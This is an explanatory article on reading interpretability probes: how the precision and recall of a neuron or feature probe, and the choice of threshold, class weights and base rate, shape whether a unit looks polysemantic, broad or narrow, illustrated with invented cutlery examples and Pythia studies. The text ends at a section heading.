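# How a probe's errors show whether a neural unit is polysemantic, too broad or too narrow

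## What a probe's false positives and false negatives measure

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers called activations, which it transforms layer by layer to produce an output. Training determines how the network computes these numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance, so interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what, if anything, each one represents. A basic tool for this is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to predict whether the input has some property, such as whether a word is a verb.

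Sometimes a probe can predict a property, such as whether a word is a verb, mostly from a single neuron. The name "verb neuron" almost never fits such a neuron exactly, and its errors suggest why. If the neuron often fires on words that are not verbs (false positives), "verb" may be too narrow a name for what it detects, or verbs may be one of several unrelated things it detects. If it fails to fire on many verbs (false negatives), "verb" may be too broad a name.

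### How one neuron becomes a detector

The general word for such a number is "unit". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats any scalar function of the network's input as a unit. This includes a single neuron, a direction (a weighted sum of many neurons), and a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a unit has one value at each token.

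*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" more strictly, to mean a value in one of the model's feed-forward layers, taken just after the layer's nonlinear function. The layer applies this function to each value separately, which makes individual values more likely to be meaningful on their own. The residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, has no such step, so there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to correspond to single concepts.

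A concept label is a yes-or-no property that people can recognise, such as "is a verb", "is French" or "is Python code". Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 such properties in seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

An ordinary linear probe multiplies every activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If it succeeds, the information is somewhere in the layer, but possibly smeared over thousands of neurons. A k-sparse probe may give a non-zero weight to at most k of them. With k = 1 the researcher has to choose a single neuron, for example the one whose average activation differs most between tokens with the label and tokens without it, and then fits a logistic regression to that neuron alone:

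probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wa + b)))

Here a is the neuron's activation, and w and b are the two fitted numbers. The probability exceeds one half exactly when wa + b is above zero. If w is positive, that happens when a is greater than −b/w. So a 1-sparse probe is a cut-off on one neuron, which counts as firing above the cut-off and silent below it. If w is negative, low activations count as firing instead. Moving the cut-off changes every count that follows, as the next section explains.

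### Precision, recall and F1

Throughout, the unit plays the predictor and the concept label plays the truth. Each token in a test set that the probe has not seen then falls under one of four headings:

- true positive (TP): the unit fires and the concept is present;
- false positive (FP): the unit fires and the concept is absent;
- false negative (FN), or miss: the unit is silent and the concept is present;
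- true negative (TN): the unit is silent and the concept is absent.

The term "false positive" is slightly misleading, because nobody trained the neuron to match the label. A false positive shows that the network sorts inputs differently from the researcher, which need not be a malfunction.

Gurnee and colleagues summarise the counts in three scores:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

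F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the unit's firings on which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the unit fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two than the ordinary average is. With precision 0.4 and recall 1, F1 is 0.57 and the ordinary average is 0.7. None of these formulas uses true negatives, which is an advantage for rare concepts. If 4% of tokens carry the label, a unit that never fires is still 96% accurate.

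### The same scores as overlapping sets

It helps to stop thinking about rates and draw two circles. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a neuron as the set of inputs that activate it, so that asking whether the neuron has learned the concept means asking how well two sets line up. Call the unit's firings N and the labelled cases C, and write |N| for the number of inputs in N. The overlap, N ∩ C, holds the true positives. Then:

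precision = |N ∩ C| / |N|

recall = |N ∩ C| / |C|

F1 = 2 |N ∩ C| / (|N| + |C|)

False positives are the part of N outside C, and false negatives are the part of C outside N. Precision and recall have the same numerator, so their ratio depends only on the relative size of the two sets: recall / precision = |N| / |C|. The unit fires more often than the label occurs if recall is higher than precision, and less often if recall is lower.

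If C lies inside N, the unit fires on every labelled case, so recall is 1. It also fires on other cases, so precision is |C| / |N|, which is below 1. If everything in N belongs to one coherent concept, the unit is broad, meaning it detects a wider concept than the label.

If the inputs on which the unit fires (N) all lie inside the set that carries the concept (C), precision is 1 but recall is only |N| / |C|. If those inputs also form a coherent concept of their own, the unit is narrow.

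A polysemantic unit responds to several concepts with no shared meaning. In the simplest case, N consists of all of C plus some unrelated set U, so recall is 1 and precision is |C| / (|C| + |U|). N also contains all of C when a unit is too broad, and the only difference is that the broad unit's extra inputs are related to the labelled ones. Knowing which inputs belong to N and C is not enough to tell whether the extra inputs are related to the labelled ones.

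When the unit and the label partly overlap, the unit makes both kinds of error and both scores fall below 1. This case leaves the most room for interpretation. The unit may detect a coherent concept that only partly matches the label. For example, if the label is "knives", the unit may detect "sharp objects", which includes razors but excludes butter knives. The unit may also detect some of the labelled cases together with something unrelated.

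Zhang and colleagues define detection and separation differently. A unit detects a concept if it covers that concept, which corresponds to a recall of 1, and they point out that a single unit can detect several concepts in this sense. Separation also requires that the unit not activate on anything else. They measure the failure to separate by the total probability of false positives and misses.

### The rule, and three units that test it

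Gurnee and colleagues give a tentative rule for interpreting these error patterns. Low precision with high recall, they write, indicates either that the neuron is highly polysemantic or that the model represents a more general feature than the label. High precision with low recall may indicate a more specific feature, as when a search for French finds a neuron for French nouns. Later in the paper, they write more cautiously that low precision with high recall "potentially suggests" a more general feature, and they add in a footnote that it is also consistent with superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

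Half of the rule therefore gives two alternatives, and an invented example shows why it must. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens comes from a kitchenware catalogue that also contains some unrelated pages. The label is "refers to a knife", and it applies to 400 tokens. Unit A fires on 1,000 tokens, all about cutlery, including the 400 about knives. Unit B fires on the same 400 and on 600 tokens about dice and poetry. Unit C (unrelated to the set C) fires only on 100 of the 400, the ones about bread knives.

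| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| False positives | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| True negatives | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,600 |
| Precision | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Unit C fits the rule's description of a narrow unit. Units A and B have identical columns, so no score computed from the four counts can distinguish the broad unit from the polysemantic one. Telling them apart requires examining what each unit's 600 false positives are.

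The researcher can also change the label. If they relabel the text for "refers to cutlery", which applies to 1,000 tokens, Unit A's precision and recall both become 1. Unit B's precision stays at 0.4, and its recall drops to 0.4 because it misses the forks and spoons. This test depends on the researcher's sense of what makes a decent label, since "refers to knives, dice or poetry" would fit Unit B perfectly. Oikarinen and colleagues allow such compound descriptions and model a polysemantic neuron as an "or" of concepts. In their scheme, a description is too specific if it names only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts or only part of a broad neuron's concept. Their classification therefore groups Units A and B together, as do the error counts for the original label.

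The example also shows that total error and F1 can rank units differently. Unit C disagrees with the label on 300 tokens and Unit A on 600, so Unit C is the better match by total error. It is the worse match by F1, because F1 compares the errors with the size of the overlap, and Unit C's overlap is small.

All of this assumes that the test data include inputs on which the unit would make mistakes, because precision is measured only against the negatives in the data. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a label for politicians. If the data contain only people's names, some of politicians and some not, a unit for everything political looks like a politician unit because it is never tested on inputs like "The Democratic Party". If the data contain politicians' names and random tokens, a unit for people in general looks like a politician unit because few of the random tokens refer to people.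 In both cases N is larger than C, but the sample contains little or none of the part of N outside C.

### When precision and recall change places

Oikarinen and colleagues note that published definitions of precision conflict because papers differ on whether they treat the label or the unit's activity as the truth. They themselves use the label as the predictor and the activity as the truth, which makes sense when the aim is to grade a verbal description of a neuron by how well it predicts when the neuron fires. They call this the simulation framing, as opposed to the classification framing, in which the neuron serves as a classifier for the concept, and they regard the choice between the two as arbitrary.

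| What happens | Unit as predictor | Label as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires, concept absent | false positive | false negative |
| Concept present, unit silent | false negative | false positive |
| Share of firings with the concept | precision | recall |
| Share of concept cases with a firing | recall | precision |

Exchanging N and C does not change which examples are true positives or true negatives. It also leaves F1 unchanged, because the set formula is symmetric in N and C.

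Applying Gurnee and colleagues' rule to numbers from the other convention can reverse its conclusion. Unit A has precision 0.4 and recall 1, but a paper in the simulation framing would report the same unit, on the same tokens, with precision 1 and recall 0.4. A reader who applied the rule to those numbers would conclude that Unit A is narrower than "knife", when it is actually broader. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking the denominator instead of relying on the score's name. A score that divides by the number of firings is precision in the sense used here, whatever the paper calls it.

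One popular evaluation is easy to mislabel for this reason. Researchers often show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a proposed description fits them. This measures the share of strong activations in which the concept is present, but not how the neuron responds to other inputs that contain the concept. That share is precision in this report's terms, and Oikarinen and colleagues correctly call it recall in theirs.

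### What counts as unrelated

Telling Unit A from Unit B depended on judging whether cutlery belongs together in a way that knives, dice and poetry do not. The example was designed to make that judgment easy.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about one token in ten thousand. The best-known real case is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). If the neuron is probed with the label "cat face", its responses to cars are false positives.

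The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer with d neurons represents n features, where n is larger than d. If n is much larger, neurons must on average respond to more than one feature each. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. A researcher can demonstrate polysemanticity on one neuron, but demonstrating superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has neurons. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A layer may have no more features than neurons and still represent them along directions that each mix several neurons, so that single neurons respond to mixtures of features. Even many clearly unrelated false positives are therefore evidence about one neuron, and only indirectly about its layer.

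The harder problem is deciding what counts as "unrelated". Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from faceted ones, which respond to different things with a shared meaning. The cutlery and the dice and poetry examples above are theirs. They also concede that "shared meaning" is, for now, subjective. The cat-and-car neuron shows how a neuron's classification can depend on this judgment. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who worked on the early studies of Inception v1, has re-examined the network and now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars, according to a summary of the debate in *Media Monitor* (2026). If he is right, the neuron should be reclassified from polysemantic to broad, even though it fires on exactly the same inputs as before. Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally that polysemanticity is relative to the human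 vocabulary one starts from. This seems unavoidable for anything based on N and C, since the researcher supplies C.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1. On this account, when a network is short of room, its neurons cover coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, so one car neuron serves for many kinds of car. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of units have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and only about 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The offshoots can be hard to recognise. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then fired on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A probe for the letters would count the phrase as a false positive, and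 a researcher who had not watched the neuron develop could easily conclude that it was polysemantic.

Under Gurnee and colleagues' rule, high recall with low precision means that a unit is either polysemantic or broad. If estimates like these hold up, it would usually be broad, but the estimates are contested. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the inner workings of leading models at less than 0.01%. Cammarata also warns against relying on the percentages, because they depend on what one counts as a single thing and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. These responses count as false positives if the cut-off for firing is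 low enough to include them.

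## How thresholds, class weights and the share of positives change the reading

Precision and recall depend on the threshold, such as the one that decides whether the Titanic neuron's weak responses count, and on the class weights and the base rate (the share of inputs in a dataset that carry the concept). Each of these can make the same unit look narrow in one experiment and broad in another. Researchers often set them without noticing, by accepting a software default or by deciding how many negative examples to collect.

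### The threshold is a cut-off on the activation

A 1-sparse probe on an activation a, with fitted numbers w and b, usually counts the concept as present when its probability exceeds 0.5. Researchers could choose any other threshold t between 0 and 1. Write logit(t) for ln(t / (1 − t)), the logarithm of the odds that correspond to t. The probability exceeds t exactly when wa + b exceeds logit(t). If w is positive, that means:

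a > (logit(t) − b) / w

Suppose w = 2 and b = −6. With t = 0.5, logit(t) is 0, so the unit counts as firing when its activation is above 3. With t = 0.9 the cut-off rises to about 4.1, and with t = 0.1 it drops to about 1.9.

Raising the cut-off can only remove firings, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, because the weakest firings tend to be the least reliable, but it can also fall. Plotting precision against recall for every possible cut-off gives the unit's precision-recall curve, and a single published pair of scores is one point on that curve.

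### Class weights move the same cut-off

When a label is rare, a probe can achieve a low training error by almost never predicting it. Researchers often compensate with a class weight r, which makes errors on labelled tokens cost r times as much as errors on the others. Training then minimises

loss = −r × (sum of ln q over labelled tokens) − (sum of ln(1 − q) over the other tokens)

where q is the probability that the probe assigns to the label. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a higher weight on the positive class favours recall over precision. It is possible to work out by how much.

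Take all the tokens on which the unit has one particular activation, and suppose that a share η of them carry the label. Their contribution to the loss is smallest when

q / (1 − q) = r × η / (1 − η)

The weight therefore multiplies the odds by r at every activation, which adds ln r to the log-odds. If the logistic curve fits the data well, w stays the same and the intercept changes from b to about b + ln r. At a threshold of 0.5, the weighted probe fires when r × η / (1 − η) exceeds 1, or equivalently when η exceeds 1 / (1 + r). With r = 4, it behaves like an unweighted probe with a threshold of 0.2.

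In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a general version of this result for changing the number of negative examples instead. Multiplying the number of negatives by 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, makes a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 act as if its threshold were 0.2. Weighting the positives by 4 has the same effect. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and setting the threshold explicitly instead.

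The most common choice of r is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives, which gives both classes the same total weight. Gurnee and colleagues trained all their probes with these balanced weights. If the base rate is p, then r = (1 − p) / p and 1 / (1 + r) = p, so at the usual threshold of 0.5, a balanced probe fires whenever the activation makes the concept more likely than its base rate. Positives make up about 11% of Gurnee and colleagues' datasets for programming languages and 50% of those for facts such as whether a person is alive. The programming-language probes would therefore act like unweighted probes with a threshold of about 0.11, and the fact probes like unweighted probes with a threshold of 0.5.

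Balanced weights can by themselves produce the pattern that suggests a broad or polysemantic unit. Suppose that 20% of tokens carry the label, and that the unit misses a share e of them and fires on the same share of the other tokens. The number of tokens it fires on is then 1 + 3e times the number that carry the label, so recall is higher than precision whenever e is above zero. With e = 0.1, recall is 0.9 and precision is 0.69. Gurnee and colleagues report that all their neurons for compound words had higher recall than precision, on datasets with 20% positives. Some of that gap could come from the weights.

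For a single unit, class weights only move the cut-off, even if the logistic curve fits badly. The probe compares one activation with one number, so the weights cannot change how tokens rank. In a logistic regression on one variable with a free intercept, w is positive whenever the unit's average activation is higher on labelled tokens than on the others. Class weights change neither average, so they cannot reverse the sign of w. A poor fit only makes ln r an inexact guide to how far the cut-off moves. Changing the threshold or the class weights therefore moves the unit along the same precision-recall curve.

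Lowering a classifier's threshold and balancing its training data can change its errors in similar ways. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regressions to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, as about 20% were. With the original data and a threshold of 0.5, the standard model detected 31% of malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of benign ones. The researchers then either lowered the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, or kept it at 0.5 and balanced the training data by resampling. With either change, the models detected 69% to 75% of malignant tumours and cleared 74% to 78% of benign ones.

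In the test set, 140 of the 674 tumours were malignant, so precision fell from about two thirds to just under half. If the model were a neuron labelled "malignant", the first pair of scores would suggest that it was narrow, and the second that it was broad or polysemantic. Yet the models ranked patients about equally well in every version.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result after retraining models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing the training data typically changed AUROC, the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, by 0.01 or less. No balancing method improved AUROC consistently, and balancing made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

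A balanced probe's output is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that the concept is present. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a standard repair, which is to subtract the following amount from the fitted intercept:

ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (y / (1 − y))]

Here τ is the fraction of tokens with the label in the population, and y is the fraction in the training sample. If the label applies to half the training tokens but only one token in a thousand in ordinary text, the correction is ln 999, or about 6.9, which turns an output of 0.5 into a probability of 0.001. The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that it does not work for SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones, because SMOTE also changes what the positives look like.

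King and Zeng also warn that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples. In a simplified case with the slope fixed at 1, their approximation gives an intercept error of about −0.05 for 10 positives among 1,000 examples, and about −0.25 for 2 among 200. Both errors are small compared with the 4.6 that balanced weights would add to the intercept at this 1% base rate.

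### Why weights can do more in probes with several units

A probe on several units ranks tokens by a weighted sum of the units' activations, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, so the ranking depends on the ratios between the coefficients. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, argues that the class balance of the training data should only shift a probabilistic classifier's threshold and leave its curve unchanged. This holds if the model is well specified, meaning that the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations. Otherwise, changing the class weights can change the ratios and reorder some tokens, which changing the threshold cannot do.

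Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, show that changing the share of positives can reverse the sign of a coefficient. In their invented example, the risk of a rare disease depends on family history, which 10% of people have, and on eating oatmeal, which half of people do. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A logistic regression with no interaction term fits a single oatmeal coefficient for both groups. That coefficient is 1.4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, which makes oatmeal appear harmful, but −0.83 when the model is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which makes oatmeal appear protective.

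This happens because logistic regression fits most closely where a change in the log-odds makes a large difference to the probability. In the whole population, that is among people with a family history, whose risk reaches 37% if they eat oatmeal. Among people without a family history, the risk is at most 0.7%, so even a bad fit on the log-odds scale adds little to the loss. In the balanced sample, their maximum risk rises to 24%, and because they are a much larger group, they start to dominate the fit.

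The same could happen if the two variables were neurons instead of oatmeal and family history. Fithian and Hastie changed the class mix by sampling, but weighting the classes has the same effect in a large dataset. A researcher who changed only the class weight could see a neuron's coefficient change sign and conclude that its firing had changed from evidence for the concept to evidence against it. In Fithian and Hastie's second example, with two continuous variables and 1% positives, the original and balanced fits have different decision boundaries and different precision-recall curves.

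Class weights can also change which units enter the probe. Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods for selecting neurons. Some rank neurons by the difference between their average activations on labelled and unlabelled tokens, and class weights do not affect this ranking. Others train a probe on many neurons and keep those with the largest coefficients, which class weights can change. With coefficient-based selection, two researchers who weight the classes differently may report errors for different neurons, even if they use the same network and labels.

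Weights and thresholds affect these probes in partly different ways, so tuning one may not make up for neglecting the other. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) shows this on an artificial, highly imbalanced dataset whose best possible F1 is 67.5%. Without a tuned threshold, the best linear classifier, a support vector machine with class costs, reached 58.0%. Tuning its threshold as well raised this to 67.5%. Logistic regression reached only 56.5%, because the true probabilities did not follow the straight-line pattern it assumes.

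If changing the class weight changes the coefficients of a fitted direction, each class weight defines a different unit. We then learn little about any one unit by comparing precision and recall across them.

### The same unit at different base rates

Changing the share of positives in the test data can alter precision even when the unit, the probe and the threshold stay the same, whereas the test data is unaffected by a new threshold or new class weights.

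Let p be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, which is the share of tokens without the concept on which the unit fires. Among n tokens, pn carry the concept and the unit fires on pnR of them. It also fires on (1 − p)nF of the others. The n cancels, which leaves:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The table applies this to a unit with R = 0.9 and F = 0.01.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Firings per labelled token |
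|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 10.9 |

In a million tokens with a base rate of 0.001, the unit fires on 900 of the 1,000 labelled tokens and on 9,990 others. The same unit looks like an almost perfect detector on a balanced dataset, but someone who tests it on ordinary text sees high recall with very low precision and may conclude that it is polysemantic. The last column is also recall divided by precision. The unit fires slightly less often than the label occurs on the balanced dataset, but almost eleven times as often on ordinary text.

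Both figures are correct: the balanced test measures how well the activation separates labelled tokens from the rest, and the test on ordinary text measures what share of firings fall on labelled tokens. The low precision doesn't by itself establish a second meaning, because the 9,990 extra firings could all belong to one unrelated concept, or they could be weak, scattered responses that pass the cut-off on 1% of the other tokens.

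Precision is easier to interpret when compared with the base rate p, which is the precision of a unit that fires at random. A precision of 0.08 at a base rate of 0.001 is more than 80 times better than chance. Williams discusses precision gain, a rescaled score that Flach and Kull introduced in 2015, and shows that it equals 1 − F/R. This unit's precision gain is 0.99 at every base rate. The score is therefore useful for comparing datasets, but it doesn't show that most of the unit's firings in ordinary text occur where the concept is absent.

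A researcher can estimate precision in natural text from a test set with a different base rate. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends measuring R and F on any convenient mix of positives and negatives, then putting the real base rate into the formula. Using simulated data, Williams applied the formula to a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and it closely predicted the precision-recall curve for a set with one positive for every ten negatives.

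F has to be measured very precisely when the concept is rare. For the unit in the table to reach a precision of 0.9 at a base rate of 0.001, F would have to be about 0.0001, or one false firing in 10,000 negatives. If a researcher tests 1,000 negatives and sees no false firings, the usual 95% upper limit for F is about 0.003, so precision in ordinary text could still be as low as 0.23. Adding more positives does not lower this limit, because F is measured only on negatives.

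The formula also assumes that the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. Elkan states this assumption in a theorem on converting probabilities from one base rate to another, and it often fails in probing because F is an average over every kind of negative in the dataset. Unit A from the earlier catalogue example fires on all cutlery and nothing else, so for the label "refers to a knife", F is the share of other cutlery among the tokens that are not about knives. That share was 600 in 9,600 in the catalogue, but it would be far lower in a collection of court judgments. Correcting for the number of knives would not fix this, because F itself was measured on a different kind of text. Similarly, one of Gurnee and colleagues' neurons could score an F1 above 0.95 for paper titles, although titles account for less than half of its activations, because the other inputs it fires on were rare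 among the negatives.

### Thresholds that maximise F1 or fix the number of firings

Researchers may choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 instead of accepting a default. They can derive this threshold from the set formula, F1 = 2|N ∩ C| / (|N| + |C|), where N is the set of firings and C is the set of labelled tokens. Suppose that lowering the threshold adds one token to N, and that this token carries the label with probability η. On average, the numerator grows by 2η and the denominator by 1. In a large dataset, F1 therefore rises if 2η is greater than the current F1 and falls if it is smaller. The best threshold is where η equals half of the highest achievable F1.

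*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, provided the probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match the true chance of the label. If the best F1 is 0.6, the threshold should be 0.3. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold should never be above 0.5. If the aim is the highest F1, an unweighted probe with the default threshold of 0.5 is therefore too strict for any imperfect unit, and makes the unit look narrower than it would at its best threshold.

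Balanced probes are not calibrated, so the limit of 0.5 does not apply to their outputs. If 1% of tokens are positive, balancing gives each positive 99 times the weight of a negative, and a true probability of 0.3 becomes an output of about 0.98. The default threshold of 0.5 is then much too low, because every token whose true probability exceeds 1% is classified as positive.

Lipton and colleagues proved that a unit with no information about the label gets its highest F1 by firing on every example. Its recall is then 1, its precision is the base rate p and its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). An uninformative unit can therefore show high recall with low precision, which is also the sign of a broad or polysemantic unit. At a base rate of 0.5 its F1 is 0.67, so a score of that size on a balanced dataset may not show any relation to the label. At a base rate of 0.04 its F1 is only 0.08.

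The best threshold also depends on the rest of the data. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. It counts as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch, but not in a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5. Likewise, the same activation may count as firing in one dataset but not in another.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe another common rule, which counts a fixed top fraction of activations as firings. If that fraction is α, the unit fires on αn of n tokens while the label applies to pn, so the ratio of recall to precision is always α / p. For a given label, the researcher's choice of α therefore determines which of the two is higher. With α = 0.01 and a label on 4% of tokens, even a perfect knife neuron cannot have a recall above 0.25, so it looks too narrow. With a label on 0.1% of tokens, its precision cannot exceed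 0.1, so it looks too broad.

| Rule for counting a firing | When the unit fires | Usual effect with a rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted probe, threshold 0.5 | η is above 0.5 | More misses, so the unit looks narrower |
| Balanced probe, threshold 0.5 | η is above the base rate | More false positives, so the unit looks broader |
| Highest F1 | η is above half the best F1 | An uninformative unit fires on everything |
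| Top fraction α | The activation is among the αn highest | Looks broader if α > p and narrower if α < p |

### A threshold sweep on a constructed unit

One cut-off can mislead, so one remedy is to try many. In the earlier catalogue of 10,000 tokens, 400 refer to knives and 600 to other cutlery. Unit X responds to all cutlery but more strongly to knives, and its activation never exceeds 1 on tokens that don't refer to cutlery.

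| Unit X fires above | Knives | Other cutlery | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 540 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 380 | 240 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 320 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 160 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

At a cut-off of 1, Unit X has the scores of a broad or polysemantic unit. At 3, it looks close to an exact knife detector, and at 4, it looks like a detector for a particular kind of knife. Only the scores at 1 suggest the correct reading, and a researcher who chose the cut-off with the highest F1 would miss it.

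Class weights could change the reading in the same way. Suppose an unweighted probe on Unit X has w = 2 and b = −6, so it predicts the label when the activation is above 3. The label covers 4% of tokens, so balancing the classes gives each positive 24 times the weight of a negative. This adds about ln 24, or 3.2, to the intercept and lowers the cut-off to about 1.4, which lies between the table's first two rows. A researcher using the unweighted probe would report a fairly clean knife neuron, while one using balanced weights on the same neuron and text would report high recall with poor precision.

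Unit Y responds to knives exactly as Unit X does, but it also responds to 300 tokens about dice rather than to other cutlery. Most of the dice tokens activate it more strongly than knives do.

| Unit Y fires above | Knives | Dice | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 380 | 300 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 320 | 290 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
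| 4 | 160 | 270 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Raising the threshold now lowers precision, because it removes knives faster than dice. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains that this can happen because precision at very high thresholds depends on the base rate and on which class is more common among the most extreme scores. The precision-recall curve can therefore start at any precision between 0 and 1.

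A single threshold works poorly for finding knives with Unit Y. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that one threshold is enough to reach the best possible F1 if the activation ranks inputs by their probability of carrying the label. Unit Y's activation does not rank them this way, because most of its firings above 5 are about dice. Counting only activations between 1 and 5 as firings would leave 360 knives and 100 dice, and raise F1 from 0.73 to 0.84. A 1-sparse logistic probe cannot set both a lower and an upper limit, so some of Unit Y's apparent errors come from the form of the probe.

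In the two tables, whether precision rises or falls with the threshold is not a reliable test of whether a unit is broad or polysemantic. Unit Z responds to knives as Unit X does, but its weaker responses are to dice and poetry instead of forks and spoons. It has the same number of tokens at each level, so every number in its table matches Unit X's. A cut-off of 4 excludes the dice and poetry tokens and makes its precision perfect, but Unit Z is still polysemantic because it responds to those tokens below the cut-off.

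Falling precision is also inconclusive. A unit for cutlery in general might respond most strongly to spoons. A probe for knives would then lose precision as the cut-off rose, even though the unit represents a single coherent concept. The fall shows only that the unit's strongest responses are mostly to something other than the label.

The sweep is still useful because it shows which activations to read. For Units X and Z, the false positives with activations between 1 and 3 would quickly show what else each unit responds to, while the strongest activations would all be on knives. For Unit Y, the strongest activations are the ones to read. Misses are harder to investigate this way. If a unit's activation is exactly zero on some labelled tokens, as can happen with sparse autoencoder latents, any cut-off low enough to recover them would also count every other zero as a detection.

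### What to report

Readers can judge a claim that a unit is narrow or broad only if they can see how the scores would change under other reasonable choices. The whole precision-recall curve, with the chosen cut-off marked, is the most useful thing to publish. The researcher should give the cut-off as both an activation value and a probability, because a probability of 0.5 means different things in weighted and unweighted probes. They should also say how they chose it, and whether they used data separate from the test set to do so. For a probe on several units, they should also report the class weights and the selected units, since changing the weights can change both the coefficients and the selection.

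A report should give the base rates of the training and test data separately, and estimate the base rate in the text or images that the claim is about. It should also give recall and the false positive rate alongside precision, so that others can recompute precision at other base rates. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes calculating precision and F1 at one fixed reference base rate, which makes scores from different datasets easier to compare. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) instead recommends drawing the curve for several plausible base rates, and uses 50%, 20%, 5% and 2% in an example. Several curves are probably better for interpreting a unit, because they show whether the conclusion holds across those base rates.

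For Unit X, such a report might describe an unweighted probe with a cut-off at an activation of 3, tested on data with a base rate of 4%. It might give a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.2% (20 false firings among 9,600 negatives). A reader could calculate from these figures that precision would fall from 0.94 to about 0.28 if only one token in a thousand referred to a knife. The reader would also need to know that 600 of the negatives were tokens about other cutlery, since all 20 false firings came from those.

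## Language-model neurons that are broader or narrower than the label

Real neurons are messier than the invented cutlery units. Gurnee and colleagues probed the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. These models are small and dated by 2026 standards, but their neurons still illustrate well the uses and limits of the rule for reading precision and recall.

The smallest model has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons in six layers, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons in 32 layers. The labels fall into ten groups, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of named people. For each model, label and layer, the researchers kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes, trained sparse probes on them and compared the probes by F1 on held-out data.

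### The passive-verb neuron

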